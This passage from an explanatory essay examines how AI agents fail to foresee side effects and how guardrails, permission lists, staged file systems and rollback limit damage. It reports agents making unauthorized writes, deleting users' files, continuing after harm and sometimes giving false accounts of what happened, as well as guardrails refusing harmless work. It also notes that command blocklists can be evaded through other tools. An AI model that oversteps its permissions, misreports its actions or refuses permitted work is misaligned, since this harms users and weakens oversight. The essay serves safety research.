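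The guardrail also stopped some harmless work. The published scores imply that, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the guardrail reduced the share of high-risk tasks completed from 37% to 13% but raised the share of low-risk tasks refused from 1% to 22%.

### What happens between prediction and action

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three levels of integration:

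- *No prediction*: the agent relies on its own reasoning.
- *Prediction-informed*: the agent can consult a predictor but may ignore its advice.
- *Prediction-constrained*: a gate checks proposed actions and sends risky ones back for revision, as in SafePred.

The experiments tested four agents on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The workflow score measures how well the agent stayed within its permissions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The household score is the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

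| Agent | Workflows: none | Workflows: informed | Workflows: constrained | Household: none | Household: informed | Household: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

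The gate raised the workflow score for all four agents, though three of them completed less of their work, by up to 8.4 points. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. Differences of two or three points may be noise, since the same Qwen agent scored between 76.8 and 78.8 in three sets of workflow runs without predictions.

Optional advice did little good, and it lowered Qwen's workflow score by 3.4 to 5.9 points with each of three predictors. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the cases counted as safety corrections. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their existing plans. One filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

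The gate also increased the agents' use of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The constrained agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on workflows and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead for workflows and three for household tasks. Several predictors found a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, yet their overall accuracy held up, which can happen because most actions are safe. The predictors also had to guess what the agent would do next to match the recording, so the drop at longer horizons doesn't measure poor foresight alone.

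The researchers then corrupted the predictions that reached the gated agents. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised Qwen's workflow safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that safety gains can persist without a meaningful prediction. But four of the five corruptions they tried, including this one, kept the original yes-or-no judgement of risk, so the gate still had a sound basis for blocking actions. The result suggests that Qwen needed the explanations to finish its work but not to stay safe. Gemini became less safe and less productive when the explanations were empty, irrelevant or garbled.

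Only one corruption reversed the judgement itself, so that the gate blocked actions it would have allowed and vice versa. Qwen's safety score then rose to 90.1, while its task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so the high score doesn't show that false predictions improve safety.

In a final test, a program ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, and the gate received the real result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, while Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Both agents still committed violations. A trial run of one action doesn't show what the agent will do later, and it can reveal only harms that the safety checks cover.

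### Three requirements for preventing a harm

To prevent a harmful effect, a system that relies on predictions must be able to express the effect, predict it, and choose its action based on that prediction.

The effect is easy to state in English as "payroll will stop", but a generated PDDL model may have no fluent for payroll, and a predictor that receives only a screenshot may get no information about which files payroll reads. A builder can test for these gaps by stating in the input that payroll reads the files, then checking whether the resulting model or prediction mentions payroll.

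A language model may fail to predict an effect that it can express. The paired test for learned models works here too, using two situations that differ only in whether payroll reads cache. The model's prediction should change between the two for deleting cache but not for deleting paper.

Even a correct prediction may not stop the agent. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one household agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the strip had no switch that the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. The new prediction still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the agent pour. To test for this failure, the builder can give the agent a true prediction that payroll will stop and see whether it leaves cache alone.

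An agent can also follow a prediction too readily. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports on a small language model, Qwen3-8B, that had to track which files were locked. The model moved a locked file in four of the test pairs when it used its own reasoning, and in 39 when the researchers gave it reasoning written for a version in which the file was unlocked. An agent that acts on a wrong prediction can therefore cause harm it would otherwise have avoided.

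Improving only one of expression, prediction and action has limited value. Suppose a system can express 95% of the harms that matter, predicts 80% of those, and acts properly on 90% of its correct predictions. By acting on its predictions, it then prevents about 68% of the harms that matter (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). Perfect prediction would raise this to only 86%.

*ANTE* (2026) tries to improve both agents' predictions and how they use them. It trains coding agents to write down the outcome they expect from each action and whether to trust that forecast, then checks the forecast against what happens. When an agent predicts failure or doesn't trust its forecast, it can compare alternative actions before choosing one. This training can teach an agent only about effects that the check detects. If the check is a set of software tests that don't cover payroll, a forecast that overlooks an effect on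 payroll will count as correct.

### Whether common sense dissolves the frame problem

A language model can discuss moving a wagon without being given a frame axiom for every object in the scene. This has encouraged the view that a system with enough common sense won't have a frame problem. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) argues that AI systems can learn what is relevant from feedback and experience in their environments. Some of the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied picked out what mattered without help. One agent, which had to clean an electric fan and had no predictor to consult, reasoned that it should switch the fan off first. Dennett's robots would have had to find the relevant consequence among thousands of irrelevant ones.

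*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that the frame problem returns as a "prediction frame problem", because language models are limited to their training data and can't keep learning as the world changes. An agent can partly get around this by reading current documents, such as payroll's configuration file, which add new facts to its input without retraining. But it first has to think of reading that file, which raises Fodor's question of how a reasoner knows what to look up.

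The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) puts the frame problem to language models as a question in plain language. A good answer shows that a model can identify what is relevant when asked, but not that it will do so unprompted in the middle of a long task. The coding agent that deleted a developer's live files could very probably have explained what a Windows junction was. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs.

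As the optimists argue, language models have removed much of the work of listing what matters in ordinary situations, which is a real advance on hand-written axioms. But a safety constraint often depends on an unusual fact about one system. General knowledge is enough for an agent to suspect that some service uses a folder called cache, but not to establish that the payroll system does. It can then check which programs read the folder, or ask the operator, before deleting it.

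## Limiting, recording and undoing changes

`dont-disturb` constraints, reachability penalties and predictive guardrails all depend on predicting what an action will do. A designer can avoid some of this prediction by listing what an action is allowed to change, then forbidding or reversing every other change.

### "And nothing else changes"

Programmers face the frame problem when they write a *contract* for a procedure. Like a planning action, a contract has a precondition, and it also has a postcondition that must hold after the procedure runs. For a backup procedure, the precondition could be `exists(i)` and the postcondition `on_tape(i)`. But a procedure that copied `i` to tape and then wiped the disk would also fulfil this contract.

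The contract lacks the clause "and nothing else changes". *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses this gap with explanation closure axioms, borrowed from AI, which list for each variable the procedures that can change it.

Many specification languages use a *modifies clause* instead, such as `modifies on_tape(i)`. This clause is a *frame condition*, which Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018) define as the part of a contract that specifies what a call may change. For the disk, the clause replaces the 18 frame axioms for the three copy actions.

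A STRIPS action is just as short, but the planner assumes that any effect missing from it won't happen. If a programmer leaves a variable out of a modifies clause, a verification tool rejects code that writes to that variable. Like a gap in Turner's list of permitted changes, the omission causes a refusal instead of an accident, at least for variables the tool can track.

### The frame rule

Checking a modifies clause is harder when two names can refer to the same thing. *Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this problem in computer memory. In this logic, {p} c {q} means that if p holds before command c, then c causes no memory fault, and q holds if c finishes. The formula x ↦ 3 describes a piece of memory whose only cell is at address x and contains 3. The command [x] := 4 stores 4 at address x.

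One might expect that any fact about variables the command doesn't assign to could be added to both sides with "and". Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, gives a counterexample, where a dash stands for any value:

{x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}

{x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

The first line is correct. The second fails when x and y are the same address, because the command then overwrites the 3. The Windows junctions caused the same problem with folders.

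Separation logic replaces "and" with the *separating conjunction*, written p * r. It holds when memory splits into two parts with no address in common, one satisfying p and the other r. The *frame rule* is then:

from {p} c {q}, infer {p * r} c {q * r}

The rule has a side condition, which is that c must not assign to any variable that r mentions. In the example, it gives:

{x ↦ − * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}

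This is correct because the precondition now guarantees that x and y are different addresses. The side condition is necessary because * divides the memory but not the program's variables. If a command assigns a different address to y, the 3 is still in memory, but y no longer points to it.

The proof relies on {p} c {q} ruling out memory faults. A command faults if it reads, writes or frees an address outside the memory it has. Since c doesn't fault, it can run with only the part of memory that satisfies p, plus any new cells it allocates. Adding the other part back doesn't change what c does, so c doesn't modify that part and r still holds.

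In *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)*, O'Hearn (2012) shows how much writing the frame rule saves. For a procedure that frees a tree's memory, the contract specifies only a tree beforehand and no memory left afterwards. Without the frame rule, the contract must also specify that every cell outside the tree keeps its contents and that unallocated memory stays unallocated. O'Hearn stresses that the gain is in simplicity, not in what can be proved in principle. Proofs can still become complicated when data structures share a lot of memory or programs run at the same time.

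The guarantee covers only what the model treats as memory. In Reynolds's model, a state consists of the values of variables and the contents of memory addresses. Suppose a modeller treats the disk as memory, with one cell for each file. The rule then proves that deleting cache leaves paper alone. For payroll, the result depends on the modeller:

- If "payroll is running" describes a part of memory that includes cache, the deletion and payroll need the same cell. No state can separate them, so the rule can't show that payroll survives.
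- If payroll's status is just a variable that the deletion doesn't assign to, the rule proves that payroll keeps running. The real service stops anyway.

### Comparing an agent's writes with its permissions

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, applies the idea of a frame condition to language-model agents. Its benchmark, SABENCH, gives each task an *authorization set*, which is the list of changes the user has permitted. The benchmark defines *collateral damage* as

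W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Here W is the set of writes the agent made, A_explicit contains the writes the task authorizes, and the backslash means "except those in". A_implicit contains only writes that mark an email as read when the agent also handles that email in some other way, such as replying to it.

The 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each has a trap, such as two emails that fit the user's description. A program replays the agent's writes, then checks separately whether they reached the goal and whether each one was authorized. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, which also has an open support ticket. Four of the 11 models replied and also commented on the ticket. A test that checked only the goal would count these runs as complete successes.

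Each model tried each task once. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorized write, and the rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Among runs that reached the goal, the share was 12.8%, but this figure includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask a question before writing anything. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run counts as reaching the goal, even if the agent guessed. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write.

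Agents made unauthorized writes about twice as often when records were linked. The rate was 22.1% when the target belonged to something like a recurring meeting or an email thread and 21.0% when related records were in different tools, compared with 11.0% and 9.4% in the other two groups. The published rates imply that the whole difference comes from the ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, the rate was about 7.7% with linked records and 9.1% without them. Links therefore seem to matter mainly because agents guess between several plausible targets.

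The measure counts breaches of permission, not harm, so on the disk it can rank the more harmful of two plans as better. Suppose the user authorizes only deleting paper. An agent that copies paper to tape before deleting it makes an unauthorized write, while one that deletes the only copy makes none. If the user authorizes deleting cache, the agent can stop payroll without any collateral damage by this measure, because payroll stops as a consequence of the permitted write and not through a separate write.

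The researchers present their boundary as a default that others can inspect, not as the only correct one. In its defense, they report that three people judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those (92.3%). In the other six, they would have allowed a write that the benchmark counted as unauthorized, so the boundary is, if anything, too strict. The 92.3% excludes the 28 writes without a clear majority, which is a large share if the boundary is meant to be clear.

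The researchers also tried looser boundaries. The overall rate fell to 13.3% when they allowed any extra change to an object the agent was already permitted to change, and to 7.6% when they counted only writes visible to outsiders. The rates still differed widely between models.

They then told three models to stop and ask before any external write or any write to something the user hadn't named. On 115 of the tasks, this cut the share of runs with unauthorized writes by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals the agents reached also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Software could prevent all unauthorized writes by blocking any write outside the authorization set. SABENCH's designers wrote that set for each task in advance, but in ordinary use someone has to work it out from the request.

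### Damage to people's files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access on people's own computers. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were issues filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

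Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated an attack. Among those that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%. Among those that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data.

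These percentages describe reported failures and don't show how often agents damage files. People are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one, and a loss that nobody notices usually goes unreported.

The reports also show why a list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute for a list of permitted changes. Many harnesses (the programs that carry out a model's commands) block commands by their text, so a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual deletion command, may still let the agent delete the same file from a Python program. Asking the user to approve each command has a similar weakness, because the approval request shows the command but not the files it will change. In 80 reports, actions went ahead without the user's review, often because the user had switched on automatic approval, known as "YOLO mode".

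Zhong and colleagues therefore moved the controls into the file system, which handles every change to a file whatever command makes it. Their system, YoloFS, does three things:

- It *stages* changes, keeping them apart from the real files until the user accepts or rejects them.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier version.
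- It controls access by file path, and can ask the user when the agent tries to open a file that no rule covers.

They tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it assumed the changes were part of the job. In one of these, a script copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

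The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. A user reviewing thousands of changed files might miss such a change. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS did not make the agent less successful, and it reduced how often the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task.

If the disk agent deletes cache under YoloFS, the real file stays in place until the user accepts the change. Payroll runs outside the agent's session, so it can still read the file. But the review will list only the deletion of cache, which the user permitted, and not that payroll will stop if the user accepts it.

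Staging also conflicts with the goal of freeing space. While the real file remains on the disk, it still takes up 7 GB, so usage stays at 95%. A snapshot on the same disk doesn't free the space either, because it must keep a deleted file's contents to be able to restore it. To free space and still be able to undo the deletion, the agent has to keep a copy elsewhere, which is why the safe plan copies paper to tape.

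### Undoing changes to programs and remote services

Restoring files may not be enough if the agent has also changed a running program or a remote database. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores all three together. Each *statepoint* it saves includes the files and running processes in the agent's sandbox (an isolated environment for its local work) and a position in the log of requests to remote services.

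A remote service may have no undo command, so Planarian prepares a *compensating action* for each request. Planarian saves the old values of any database rows the agent changes or deletes, and records which rows the agent adds. To roll back, Planarian applies the compensating actions in reverse order, then restores the local files and processes. The agent keeps its record of what went wrong so it can try something else.

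Before carrying out a request to these services, Planarian checks whether it can compensate for the request, and rejects it if it can't. The agent may therefore make only changes that the system can reverse. This rule is useful, but the prototype can compensate only for changes to SQL databases. Once someone has read an email, no compensating action can remove what they learned from it.

Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the part of the remote service that the agent uses. If the agent raises a salary in the database from 3,000 to 4,000 and a clerk then corrects it to 3,500, rolling back the agent's change could restore 3,000 and erase the clerk's correction.

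In tests on system administration, software configuration and databases, Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion times. These tests replayed recorded runs and rolled back at the end, so they show that undoing changes can take little extra time. They don't show that an agent or user will know when to do it. An agent did choose when to go back in tests on three video games, but the end of a round made failure obvious in those games.

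### Which effects still need prediction

A rollback also has to come in time. Suppose the agent deletes cache at noon, payroll tries to read it at midnight and crashes, and the operator notices at nine the next morning. A snapshot can restore cache, and a statepoint that includes payroll can also restore the running service, but neither can make the midnight payment arrive on time. The operator can pay the staff late, but someone may already have missed a rent payment.

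The table compares the safeguards on four possible effects.

| Effect | Does a list of permitted writes forbid it? | Does a record of file changes show it? | Does a rollback reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes old.log without permission | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent deletes cache with permission, and payroll stops | no | only the deletion | yes, if the snapshot includes payroll |
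| Payroll misses a payment | no | no | no |
| The agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger | yes, if the list also covers reading and sending | no | no |

The agent, or whoever sets its permissions, must predict irreversible effects because it is too late to prevent them afterwards. For example, they must know that opening a file would expose a password or that a missing cache would delay wages. They must also predict effects outside the recorded system, such as those of an email or a payment. A log may show that the agent sent a message, but it doesn't show what the recipient did next, and restoring the system from the log doesn't undo what the recipient did.

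Harm that follows from a permitted change is harder to prevent by tightening the list of permitted writes. Software can enforce such a list without predicting anything, because it can check each write before carrying it out. The user could instead list permitted effects, allowing `exists(cache)` to change but not `running(payroll)`. The software would then have to predict that deleting cache stops payroll, or wait until payroll has stopped and report the breach.

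Staging can reduce how often the agent needs such predictions. If it can rearrange staged files freely, a careful check is needed only before accepting the changes or sending something outside. On the disk, that check could start from the short list of files about to disappear.
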